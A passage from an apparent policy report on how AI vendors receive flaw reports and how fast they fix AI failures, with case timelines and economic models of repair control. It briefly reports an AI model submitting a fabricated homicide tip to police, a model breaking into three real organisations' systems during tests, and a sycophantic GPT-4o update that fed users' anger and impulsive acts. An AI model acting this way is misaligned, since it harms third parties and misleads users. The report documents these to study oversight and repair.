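Vendors reply that many of these reports describe known limits of the technology, or people abusing a feature that works as designed. OpenAI told researchers that problems with what a model says are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and because preventing all of them may be impossible. Other reasons that Piao and colleagues collected include a lack of evidence of real impact (eight vendors), behaviour that the vendor regarded as expected (seven), and failures that nobody could reliably reproduce (five).

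There is a good deal of truth in this reply. A vendor that paid for every new wording of a known prompt injection would be paying for near-duplicates. If someone spends an hour making a chatbot swear and nobody else sees the result, the vendor can reasonably assign its engineers to other work. Bug bounties also have limited budgets, and a vendor that excludes a flaw from its bounty may still read reports about it without paying for them.

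The argument is weaker when the harm falls on someone who did nothing to provoke it. Annie hallucinated the diabetes it added to a London patient's record, and a vendor could truthfully say that language models are known to hallucinate, but the patient had not abused any feature. The vendor of such a tool could also filter out some invented diagnoses without eliminating hallucination, so the lack of a root fix is no reason to skip a mitigation. If the vendor closes the report as expected behaviour without considering one, it hides a delay in reducing the harm.

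Vendors also need to be careful when they require a failure to be reproducible, because a rare failure seldom shows up in a few tries. Someone who documents five failures in 500 tries has reported a real problem, and the vendor would need a test of similar size to dismiss it. GitHub makes some exclusions because it accepts a low risk in exchange for usability, which may well be sensible. But its users bear part of that risk, and they can't judge the tradeoff unless they know how often the failure happens.

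When a security bounty excludes a report, what matters most is whether the report can be submitted elsewhere. Google runs a separate programme for abuse of its products. Anthropic has extended its bounties to the safeguards on its models, although Longpre and colleagues describe that programme as invitation-only. OpenAI has a form for reporting harmful content. With such channels, exclusion from a security bounty need not delay a fix, provided that someone who can change the product reads the reports. Outsiders usually can't tell whether anyone does. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track reports of harmful content, even if they don't put all of it in scope, and share data with outside researchers, who could then see whether a known problem was improving.

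### One report for several vendors

A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so the finder may need to warn several vendors. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations by hand could take a day or more.

FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, is meant to reduce this work. They compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including developers, security researchers and people who run incident databases. Some of the security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had found.

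Longpre and colleagues identified five obstacles. Reporting channels are hard to find, they differ in what they accept and how they classify it, and their forms have anywhere from seven to 53 questions. The researchers also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Finally, some evidence is illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children made with an image generator. Someone who attaches it to a report may commit a crime, and few of the forms include a warning about this.

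Someone reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI first states whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tool does not accept reports involving such material and directs the finder to the proper authorities. For other reports, it shows only the questions relevant to that kind of flaw. Six fields are required, and the longest version has 30, a compromise between finders who wanted a short form and vendors who wanted detail. When the finder names a model, the software suggests its developer and other organisations that may need to know. The finder chooses among them, and the software sends each one the answers in a single machine-readable file.

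Outsiders could report AI flaws to CERT/CC, which already coordinates the repair of ordinary software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts will review the reports and, if warranted, coordinate disclosure among the affected vendors. They can also give a flaw a public identification number so that companies using the model learn about it. This matters because the person who finds a flaw in one product rarely checks all the others built on the same technology.

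FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when its makers released it on 1 July 2026. Anyone could prepare and download a report, but only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly from the tool. Longpre and colleagues left its effect on reporting and triage for later research, and there is no evidence yet that it has shortened a repair. It could plausibly save finders time and get warnings to more vendors. It could also flood vendors with slight variations on the same jailbreak, which security researchers warned about during the consultation. Each vendor still decides which kinds of report it accepts, so a finder could reach 12 vendors in one afternoon and have most of them decline the report.

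### The legal risk of testing

A vendor's terms of service can forbid customers to reverse-engineer a model or get around its safeguards, which outside testers may need to do to diagnose a flaw. The sample report about ada and babbage acknowledges that the attack may have broken such terms. A vendor can stop the work without suing by closing the researcher's account, which ends their access to a hosted model.

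Some vendors offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the vendor's rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't, or roughly one in five of all 264 vendors. The rules can be vague. Many policies require researchers to obey all applicable laws without naming any, and one prohibits "any actions that could potentially harm our LLM systems", which a cautious researcher could read as covering most useful tests. If a policy excludes jailbreaks, its safe harbour may not protect people who test for them. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) urges vendors to protect responsible researchers and to offer bounties for a wider range of flaws.

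US copyright law adds another risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act generally prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which can include software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress may grant temporary exemptions on the Copyright Office's recommendation. One covers good-faith security research. In 2023 the Office received a petition for another, which would have let researchers bypass these measures to study bias in generative AI.

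The Copyright Office refused the proposed exemption in October 2024, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported, and an official said the request fell outside section 1201. The decision left a division much like the one in the vendors' policies. A researcher who checks whether a model leaks private data may be able to rely on the existing security exemption, while one who checks it for racial bias probably can't. The refusal may matter less than it seems, though, because typing questions into a model they have paid to use doesn't obviously break a digital lock, and an exemption from section 1201 would not have stopped a vendor from closing an account for breach of contract.

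In the round now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office announced on 28 October 2026 that it intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which it will examine afresh (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The security research exemption is therefore likely to survive. The Office has grouped the contested renewal and the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, with the first comments due on 7 December 2026 and the last on 22 March 2027. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) describes only some of the ten, including smart televisions, video games and repair, and none of those it describes covers AI research. Petitions closed in August 2026, so if none of them covers research into AI bias or harmful output, the next regular chance for an exemption will be in the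 round that takes effect in October 2030.

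## How long do AI vendors take to correct known failures?

Organisations fix fewer than half of the serious flaws that security testers find in their AI applications, though the share is rising. The largest dataset comes from Cobalt, a company that sells penetration tests, in which outsiders attack a customer's systems with permission and report the weaknesses. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 of these tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Customers had fixed 38% of the high-risk findings in AI applications, the lowest rate for any type of test but up from 21% a year earlier.

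The typical organisation fixes 86% of all its high-risk findings, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the 38%. The 38% is calculated by pooling every customer's AI findings, so a few companies with many neglected flaws can pull it down. Those companies barely affect the 86%, which describes a typical company. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025), the previous year's edition, allows a fairer comparison. It reports that customers had fixed 69% of all serious findings but only 21% of those in AI applications.

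### Are customers waiting for their vendors?

In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, chief technology officer Gunter Ollmann attributes the low repair rate largely to faults in the models themselves, "which security professionals often cannot fix directly". If he is right, vendor control delays many repairs. But Cobalt has a commercial interest in this explanation, because it sells continuous testing, which Ollmann advises companies to do instead of waiting for vendors.

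Many of the flaws were also in the customers' own code. Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* lists the most common findings from its AI tests in 2024. SQL injection, an old weakness in how websites pass commands to databases, came first with 19.4%, and another ordinary web flaw made up 9.7%. A customer's programmers can repair both without touching the model. Prompt injection, which is much harder to remove, made up 11.5%. If customers had repaired the two web flaws and little else, the overall repair rate would have been somewhere near the 21% Cobalt reported, which would fit Ollmann's explanation. That is a guess, because the list covers findings of every severity and Cobalt doesn't break down the repairs by type of flaw.

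Cobalt also describes four flaws that its testers found at unnamed customers. In one, a tutoring chatbot could be talked into discussing subjects unsuitable for its students. In another, a fraud-detection tool revealed personal data. Customers could apply most of the recommended remedies themselves, such as filtering the answers, restricting the data that the model could reach or limiting the number of requests. These mitigations leave the model as easy to manipulate as before, but a customer who can't retrain it can still do a lot to limit the harm. Cobalt says customers also leave flaws unaddressed because they launch products in a hurry, bring in security staff late and sometimes decide to live with the risk.

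When customers fixed a serious AI flaw, they took 19 days on average, the shortest time for any type of test. SC Media's *GenAI vulnerabilities fixed only 21% of the time after pentesting* gives a median of 67 days for flaws of all kinds. The 19-day average leaves out every flaw that nobody fixed, so it makes the response look better than it is. A company that fixes 21 out of 100 flaws within three weeks and never fixes the other 79 would still have an average repair time of under three weeks.

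This combination of quick repairs and many abandoned flaws could have two explanations. Customers may fix their own code promptly and then wait for vendors to fix the models, or they may do the easy jobs and put off the hard ones, whoever controls the model. Ollmann's remarks to SC Media are consistent with both. Ollmann said that users depend on the source of a model for its updates, and included open-source models, which users are free to alter. For those users, the obstacle is a lack of skill or time rather than a vendor's control.

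Organisations that can make a repair don't always make it quickly, either. Cyentia Institute found that, across all kinds of systems, the best organisations fix half their high-risk findings within 10 days, while the slowest tenth take 249 days. Vendor control also doesn't easily explain the rise from 21% to 38%, since vendors of hosted models kept that control throughout the year. Customers may have become better at mitigation, or vendors may have become quicker. Some of the rise may also come from customers eventually resolving older findings, because Cobalt began testing these applications only in 2022.

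### One researcher's reports to many vendors

Cobalt's figures cover companies that build on AI models. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, privately reported flaws to the vendors of AI coding agents, which write and run software for their users. He then published a report almost every day in August 2025. *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), on his blog Embrace the Red, says that many vendors fixed the flaws quickly, some within days, while others ignored the reports for months and a few stopped answering.

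Security researchers commonly give a vendor 90 or 120 days before they publish. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) reviewed the first 15 reports in mid-August 2025 and found that vendors had fixed some of the flaws but had missed the deadline in "an alarming number of cases", which it did not count. Embrace the Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, without the dates on which Rehberger reported each flaw or the vendor fixed it. Three posts about a tool called Amp announce a fix in their titles. Three more, about Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, concern flaws with public identification numbers, which often accompany a fix. Vendors therefore fixed at least three of the flaws and probably six. The list doesn't show whether the others were fixed, so the percentage fixed can't be calculated from it.

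Some flaws apparently stayed open longer. In February 2026, *Agentic ProbLLMs*, a paper about the same project, still described the vendors' responses as ranging from rapid fixes to "delayed or absent remediation".

Willison suspected that most of the unfixed flaws were ones where a fix would have made the tool much less useful. An agent that can't reach the internet or run commands is safer, but it can't do much of what people buy it for. Rehberger thought some vendors didn't seem to know how to deal with these flaws, and noted that they kept adding riskier features anyway. The vendors in this group received similar reports at about the same time, and most of them had sole control of their products. Some fixed the flaws within days and others let months go by, so the delay must depend heavily on what a vendor is willing to give up for safety. Users could disable features or abandon the tool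 to protect themselves only once they knew about the flaw, and in several posts Rehberger gives this as his reason for publishing.

### Five cases with dates

Individual cases can show which stage of a correction took the most time. The table covers five. Two involve Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, because the law requires it to file dated accounts of its recalls.

| Case | Start | First outside notice | Vendor's acknowledgement | First mitigation | Lasting fix | Outside check |
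|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 July 2026 | None known before Anthropic's own | 7 October 2026, to the police | Suspension of live internet access in internal tests, announced 9 October | Unclear | None known |
| Flattering GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | User feedback, by 27 April | By 29 April | New standing instructions, late on 27 April | Return to the earlier version, 28–29 April | None required |
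| Waymo cars passing school buses | First known event 22 September 2025 | First related citation, 25 September | Letter to Austin schools, 5 November; recall filed 10 December | Software update, 5–17 November | Not established | Federal investigations since October 2025; review of the fix since November 2026 |
| Waymo cars on flooded roads | First known event 20 April 2026 | None in Waymo's account | Recall filed 6 May | Restrictions on where and when cars drive, 20 April | In development as of the May filing | Federal recall process |
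| Epic's sepsis model | Before 2021 | University of Michigan study, June 2021 | Epic says it began work in February 2021 | Hospitals could adjust the model | New model, reported in October 2022 | The Michigan study, of the old model |

### When nobody notices

Anthropic was slow to notice and report a false tip that its model sent to police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026), Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and the model submitted a made-up tip on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic informed the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip.

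The police had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little damage, but they called the delay "unacceptable". They had no evident way to trace the tip to an AI system, and there was no deployer to catch the mistake because Anthropic was running the test itself. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, says that Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding this and other cases. The suspension prevents the model from sending another false tip in those tests, but it doesn't change what the model would do if it had access.

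A similar delay had happened earlier in 2026. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reported that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. The earliest cases dated from April, and Anthropic disclosed them in July. In this case the victims could in principle have noticed first, since the break-ins happened on their own machines, but two of them had not detected anything. Anthropic said that its instructions had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but that a misunderstanding with the company's evaluation partner meant Claude did have access.

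Rare faults in a hosted model are particularly easy to miss because a customer who gets an occasional bad answer can't easily tell a fault from bad luck. Willison quoted a notice in which Anthropic said a bug had worsened a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September 2025, with the effect growing in the last week. The bug lasted a month even though Anthropic could look across all its customers. People who run an open-weight model might find such a fault sooner by comparing their copy with someone else's, if they think to do so.

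### When the vendor disagrees

OpenAI took no more than five days to correct an update that had made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, too agreeable. The model flattered users, but it also endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to reward agreeable answers. Together with other changes, this weakened the training signal that had limited flattery.

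OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff could see something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got the old version first and that paying users were due to get it later on 29 April.

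The most avoidable loss of time came before the release. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the company had no specific test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version, so it released the update. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. This is the company's own account, but it is unflattering enough to be fairly believable. Nobody outside OpenAI could have replaced the model for all of ChatGPT's users any faster. But OpenAI could have let each user choose between the old and new versions, so that those who disliked the update could have switched back on the first day.

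Waymo and the school district in Austin, Texas, disagreed about what should happen while a fix was still unproven. Waymo owns its cars, so it is both the vendor and the deployer. According to Waymo's chronology in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, a software release that reached most of the cars in mid-September 2025 changed how they predict what other vehicles will do. The new software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out.

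The first known case of Waymo's school bus fault was on 22 September. A news report about a Waymo car that drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta that day led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause that month. A company committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November. The rollout finished 56 days after the first known case and 18 days after the approval. Waymo counted 12 police citations related to the fault and no collisions.

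Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter in which the Austin school district complained that five of the 19 violations it had recorded came after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. Some of the cars in those five cases may not yet have received the update. But Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reports a 20th citation on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo told the district that it had fixed the problem, so a pending update can't explain that violation.

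The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during the hours when children travel to and from school. Waymo "disagreed with our risk assessment and refused to cease operations", a district spokesperson told Community Impact. Waymo believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By late January 2026, the district had documented 23 violations, Education Week (2026) reported.

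One of the later violations had a different cause from the one Waymo had repaired. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a school bus on 12 January. The car then asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, as did five other vehicles. The November update could therefore have removed the original fault and still left children exposed to the same danger.

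Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported in November that NHTSA was reviewing whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the update was complete. Most incidents could fall after the update even if the rate per mile dropped sharply, because the faulty release had been widely in use for only about two months, while the period since the fix is close to a year. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). But police can issue a citation only after someone records and reports a violation, and schools close for the summer.

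In this case an outsider had a remedy ready, but the vendor's control prevented its use. A pause would have left riders with less service. If Waymo is right about human drivers, the pause might not have made the children safer, because people would have taken other cars. The district still had to accept Waymo's estimate of a risk to its own pupils.

### When the fix is hard to build

After one of its cars drove into floodwater, Waymo restricted where its cars could go before it had a final remedy. On 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car detected water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in anyway. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep its cars away from places where they might encounter flooded high-speed roads. It decided on a recall four days later and was still developing the final remedy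 when it filed the report on 6 May. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the flaw may have existed for years before the incident.

This is a stronger example of fast mitigation than the flattery case, because Waymo acted within a day and the regulator has a dated record of it. Waymo could evidently limit when and where its cars drove at short notice, so it could probably have offered the Austin schools something similar, but it judged that the school buses did not justify it.

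Waymo has had more trouble with closed freeway lanes. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work zones* (2026) reported a recall in June, after at least 13 cases. According to NHTSA's recall letter, Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on software to recognise and avoid the work zones. In late November, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reported a further recall after 11 entries into closed lanes. Waymo again had no final fix and was keeping its cars off freeways. A second recall for much the same failure suggests that the first correction did not solve the problem. An independent repairer would have been unlikely to do better, since the job needs Waymo's code, its driving records and a fleet to test on.

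Epic's sepsis model is an older example of slow engineering. News of its replacement came in October 2022, about 16 months after the University of Michigan's study. Building a new model takes time, so part of the delay was probably unavoidable. Hospitals that had tested the old model on their own patients and knew how badly it performed could act sooner by adjusting it or ignoring its alarms. The Michigan researchers did not need Epic's permission to run that test on hospital records.

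Vendors that ran the system themselves could get a finished correction to everyone quickly because they didn't have to wait for customers or dealers. OpenAI took about a day to restore its old model, and Waymo took 12 days to update its fleet in stages. Both companies used some of that time to check that the change was safe.

### What nobody has measured

No public record covers repair times across AI vendors. Building one would require the date of the first report, the date of the fix and evidence that the failure stopped. Piao and colleagues found that many vendors have no channel for reports, so the date of the first report is often missing. Cobalt's data record whether a customer closed a finding, but the problem can return after that, as the school bus failure may have.

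The cases with good dates are also unrepresentative. Waymo's timelines are detailed because US rules require a company that recalls vehicles to explain when it learned of the defect and what it did. OpenAI published its timeline voluntarily, after an embarrassing failure visible to millions of people. Failures that a vendor fixed quietly in an hour, or never fixed, don't appear in either kind of record. Even the regulator's records have gaps, and Bot Mutiny notes that the total number of incidents is confidential in NHTSA's filing on the school buses.

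No one has published a matched comparison of hosted and open-weight models either. Without one, we can't conclude from a hosted vendor's slow repair that outsiders would have been faster. Rehberger's reports could be a modest start, because he tested many coding agents within a few months and found similar flaws in them, including closed products such as Devin and open-source ones such as OpenHands. But these agents differ in whether the software around the model is open, so comparing them would not settle the question for the models themselves. Someone would also have to collect the dates from each post and test whether each fix still works.

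## Why do sellers keep repair to themselves, and how does that affect speed?

A seller that keeps repair to itself can charge more for it, but economists disagree about whether its customers end up worse off. Much of their debate concerns a 1992 US Supreme Court case in which independent repair firms accused Kodak of refusing to sell them spare parts for its copiers. It wasn't obvious how Kodak could gain from overcharging for repairs, because customers who felt cheated could buy a rival's copier next time.

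Economists' theories of why sellers keep repair to themselves are mostly about price. They treat a repair as something a customer buys rather than waits for, so they explain why a seller wants control over repairs better than how quickly the seller will make them.

### Buyers who count the cost of repairs

The economist Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that competition to sell machines can protect customers even if only the manufacturer does repairs, because buyers consider the combined cost of the machine and its upkeep. Suppose two companies each spend $10,000 building a copier and $5,000 repairing it over its lifetime. If one of them charges $8,000 for repairs, it has to sell the copier for $7,000, or well-informed buyers will choose its rival. Customers then get back the extra $3,000 they pay for repairs as a discount on the copier.

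The American Antitrust Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for competition, explains Shapiro's argument in a court brief using the example of cheap razors and expensive blades. People who rarely shave pay less overall than people who shave every day, but the manufacturer earns only a normal profit. The brief supports a company that repairs instruments for surgical robots. The institute contends that Shapiro's reasoning doesn't apply there because the robots' manufacturer allegedly has 99% of the market. A hospital can't demand a discount if it has no other robot to buy.

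Shapiro's argument also requires buyers to estimate repair costs before they choose, or to rely on a warranty or the seller's reputation. Shapiro expected competition to favour manufacturers that made stronger commitments. A manufacturer could still surprise its customers by tightening its repair policy after the sale, but in Shapiro's view the damage would last only until customers could switch. Shapiro concluded that serious or lasting harm to consumers was likely to be rare.

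The assumption of competition holds fairly well for general-purpose AI models, which several companies sell. It holds less well for an AI tool that comes with a hospital's records software, because the hospital is unlikely to replace the whole system over one bad tool.

The assumption that buyers can judge repairs in advance mostly fails for speed. A company choosing an AI model can compare prices and try out the answers, but it can't look up how long each vendor takes to correct a known flaw. If one vendor needed a week and another six months, a buyer would probably not find out until something went wrong. Competition could therefore keep AI systems cheap without making vendors correct them quickly.

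### Customers who can't easily leave

Other economists had less faith in competition, because once a customer has built its work around a product, the seller can overcharge for repairs by almost as much as it would cost the customer to switch. *Competition, Monopoly Maintenance, and Consumer Switching Costs* (Morita and Waldman, 2006) quotes a court filing in the Kodak case about a customer called CSC, whose Kodak machines ran with specially adapted software. Adapting the software to another manufacturer's machines would have cost several hundred thousand dollars, and reformatting the data and retraining the operators would have cost hundreds of thousands more.

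A seller that exploits its existing customers risks losing future ones. *The Economics of Customer Lock-In and Market Power in Services* (Borenstein, MacKie-Mason and Netz, 1994) found that concern for reputation may stop manufacturers from taking full advantage of locked-in customers, but doesn't generally bring repair prices down to the competitive level. *When Does Aftermarket Monopolization Soften Foremarket Competition?* (2016) makes a more serious objection to Shapiro's argument, which is that control of repairs can also weaken competition for the original product. If so, buyers don't get the full discount that is supposed to make up for expensive repairs.

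Lock-in varies a lot among AI customers. A shop whose chatbot is built from a hosted model and a page of standing instructions could probably change vendors within days. A hospital would need much longer to replace a diagnostic tool it has tested on its own patients. Reputation should matter a good deal to AI vendors at present, because they are still competing for many new customers. However, it protects existing customers only if potential customers hear about slow repairs.

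An AI vendor would also exploit lock-in differently from Kodak. It usually can't charge subscribers for a fix, but it can save money by assigning fewer engineers to the work, which makes its locked-in customers wait longer.

### Heavy users and wasteful repairs

Another reason to control repairs is to charge some customers more than others. Heavy users tend to need more repairs, so a manufacturer can sell its machine cheaply to attract light users and earn more from heavy users through repairs. According to *Refusals to Deal, Price Discrimination, and Independent Service Organizations* (Chen and Ross, 1993), a manufacturer may refuse to supply parts to independent repairers because they would defeat this strategy by undercutting its repair prices. Chen and Ross consider it unclear whether society gains from stopping this kind of pricing. They also warn that a court order to supply parts could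 do harm by leading the manufacturer to lower the quality of its product.

The vendor of a hosted model has little need to identify heavy users through expensive repairs, because it can count and charge for every token they use. But charging customers different prices could still affect how quickly it fixes failures. A vendor that sells priority support has some reason to keep its ordinary service slower, since few customers would pay extra if everyone got fixes just as fast.

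Morita and Waldman give a more favourable account of repair monopolies. Suppose a copier costs $1,000 to make, but the manufacturer charges locked-in customers $1,300 for a replacement. One customer's old copier needs $1,150 of work, after which it would serve as well as a new one. If independent mechanics do the work at cost, the customer will choose the repair, although making a new copier would use $150 less in labour and materials. A manufacturer that also controls repairs can set both prices so that the customer replaces the copier. It keeps the savings, but manufacturers expect such savings and compete for new customers by lowering their initial prices, so consumers gain in the end.

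This result holds only if the market for new machines is perfectly competitive, customers face switching costs, and the manufacturer cannot promise its future replacement prices. If it could make that promise, it would offer replacements at cost, and customers would choose sensibly without a repair monopoly. Morita and Waldman reply that a long-term contract containing such a promise can create other problems, because the manufacturer might secretly make the machine less durable.

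In *Competition, Monopoly, and Aftermarkets*, Carlton and Waldman found other situations where a repair monopoly prevents waste, and wrote that their results "should give courts pause before intervening in aftermarkets". The version published in 2010 analyses three of these situations and suggests that efficient repair monopolies may be much more common than earlier research implied. These papers show that a repair monopoly can be efficient, but they don't measure how often real ones are.

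Morita and Waldman's copier argument is a weak defence of exclusive control over AI repairs, because it concerns customers who repair too much, whereas the usual complaint about AI is that nobody repairs a known flaw. The closest parallel is a customer who would rather have the vendor keep patching an old model than switch to its successor. That choice isn't necessarily wasteful, because it may spare the customer the expense of testing everything again.

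### How sellers respond to a right to repair

A law that makes independent repair easier can also change what manufacturers charge for the product itself. Jin, Yang and Zhu (2023) studied this in *Right to Repair* with a mathematical model of a monopoly manufacturer. Its product lasts at most two periods and may break after the first, and owners can resell it. The manufacturer repairs it more cheaply than anyone else and at least as well, and the law reduces the cost of independent repair.

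The effect of a law that makes repair easier depends on how much the product costs to make. If it is cheap to make, like a phone or a microwave, the manufacturer would rather sell a new one than see the old one repaired. When repair gets easier, the manufacturer cuts the price of new products so that people keep replacing their old ones. Consumers gain, but they throw away more. If the product is very expensive to make, the law changes little, because the manufacturer already repairs it for free so that it lasts longer and sells for more.

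Between these extremes, the price of a new product first falls as independent repair gets cheaper and then rises. Once repair is cheap enough, the manufacturer stops trying to prevent it, offers free repairs and charges more for the new product. Consumers can then be worse off than before the law, even though repairs cost them less. In the worst case, the manufacturer also earns less and environmental damage increases. Manufacturers that can change a product's durability make it less durable when cutting prices and more durable when raising them.

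Yang (2023), in *The Strategic Response to the Right to Repair*, describes later work by other researchers, who found that a right to repair can lead manufacturers of cheaply made products to lease them instead of selling them. As owners, the manufacturers can then retire working products early to keep prices up. In later research that includes competing manufacturers, Yang found that the law can shift competition from product prices to repair services. Product prices then rise, and consumers lose overall. Someone worried mainly about slow fixes might still welcome competition over repairs, even at a higher price.

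Few of these assumptions fit AI. Customers normally can't resell access to a hosted model, and software doesn't wear out one copy at a time. An extra copy of a trained model costs very little to make, but that isn't enough to put AI in the same group as phones, because training the model also costs money. The specific predictions about prices are therefore of little use for understanding AI.

The leasing result is more relevant because a subscription to a hosted model already resembles a lease. A law that let customers repair only the models whose weights they hold might give vendors another reason not to release any weights. If vendors released none, customers would have no models to repair under the law.

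### A simple model of speed

A short calculation can show how control over repairs might affect their speed. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration.

Suppose fixing a flaw in T days costs K/T, so a rushed fix costs more than a slow one. The flaw does h dollars of harm a day until it is fixed. The vendor pays for the whole fix but bears only a share s of the harm, through refunds, lost customers or lawsuits, so its total cost is K/T + s·h·T. Waiting one more day saves the vendor roughly K/T² on the work but adds s·h to its share of the harm. Its total cost is lowest when these amounts are equal, so it chooses T = √(K/(s·h)). Society bears all the harm, so for society s is 1 and the best time is √(K/h).

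Suppose K is 1,000,000 dollar-days, so that a fix in 10 days costs $100,000 and a fix in five days costs $200,000. Suppose also that the flaw does $10,000 of harm a day. The total cost to society is then lowest when the fix takes 10 days: $100,000 for the work and $100,000 in harm. A vendor that bears 4% of the harm minimizes its own cost by taking 50 days. This saves $80,000 on the work but raises the harm to $500,000, for a total cost of $520,000.

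Suppose instead that a deployer makes the fix. It bears 36% of the harm because the failures affect its own customers, but it knows the system less well than the vendor does, so fixing the flaw in any given time costs it four times as much. The deployer takes about 33 days and spends $120,000 on the work, while the flaw does about $333,000 of harm. The total is about $453,000, which is $67,000 less than when the vendor makes the fix.

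Exclusive control is therefore better in this example only if outside fixes would add more than about $67,000 in expected damage. If a botched repair would do $500,000 of damage, the deployer would have to be about 13 percentage points more likely than the vendor to botch it, but at $5 million of damage, a difference of 1.3 points would be enough. When a system is dangerous, a small drop in repair quality can outweigh a 17-day gain in speed.

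*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* found a similar delay in fixes for security holes in ordinary software. In its model, a public body decides how long to keep a hole secret, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. The vendor typically releases it later than would be best for society, but the public body can hurry the vendor by shortening the period of secrecy. The paper also found that a longer period doesn't always produce a better patch. A slow vendor may be testing carefully or just saving money.

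### What changes the answer

The deployer's advantage in the example is fragile. The table shows what happens to the time and the total cost when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Vendor's time | Total cost with the vendor | Deployer's time | Total cost with the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 50 days | $520,000 | 33 days | $453,000 |
| The vendor bears 25% of the harm | 20 days | $250,000 | 33 days | $453,000 |
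| Vendor and deployer each bear half their original share | 71 days | $721,000 | 47 days | $556,000 |
| The fix costs the deployer eight times as much as the vendor | 50 days | $520,000 | 47 days | $641,000 |
| The same flaw affects 100 deployers | 5 days | $5.2 million | 33 days each | $45.3 million |

The number of customers makes the biggest difference. If the flaw does $10,000 of harm a day at each of 100 deployers, the vendor's 4% share comes to $40,000 a day, and the vendor makes the fix once, in five days. If the deployers made the fix themselves, each would take 33 days, and all 100 would do the same work. With only two deployers, the total cost is still lower when the vendor makes the fix (about $735,000, compared with $907,000), although the deployers would finish two days sooner. With three, the vendor is also faster.

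This favours exclusive control for flaws that affect everyone in the same way, as the flattering version of GPT-4o did. It doesn't help with a flaw that harms one customer, such as dictation software that mishears the accents of one hospital's doctors. Only one of the vendor's customers, who may number in the thousands, is losing money, so the calculation is the same as in the original example, or worse if its engineers have more widespread problems to fix first. An independent repairer could also serve many deployers and spread the cost among them, much as Unsloth's corrections to Phi-4 served anyone who wanted them.

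The share of harm that the vendor bears matters almost as much. If it rose from 4% to only about 5.4%, the deployer's advantage would disappear. Further increases have diminishing effects on speed because the time to correction is inversely proportional to the square root of the vendor's share. A vendor has to bear four times as much of the harm to halve its time to correction, and one that bears a quarter of the harm still takes twice as long as it should.

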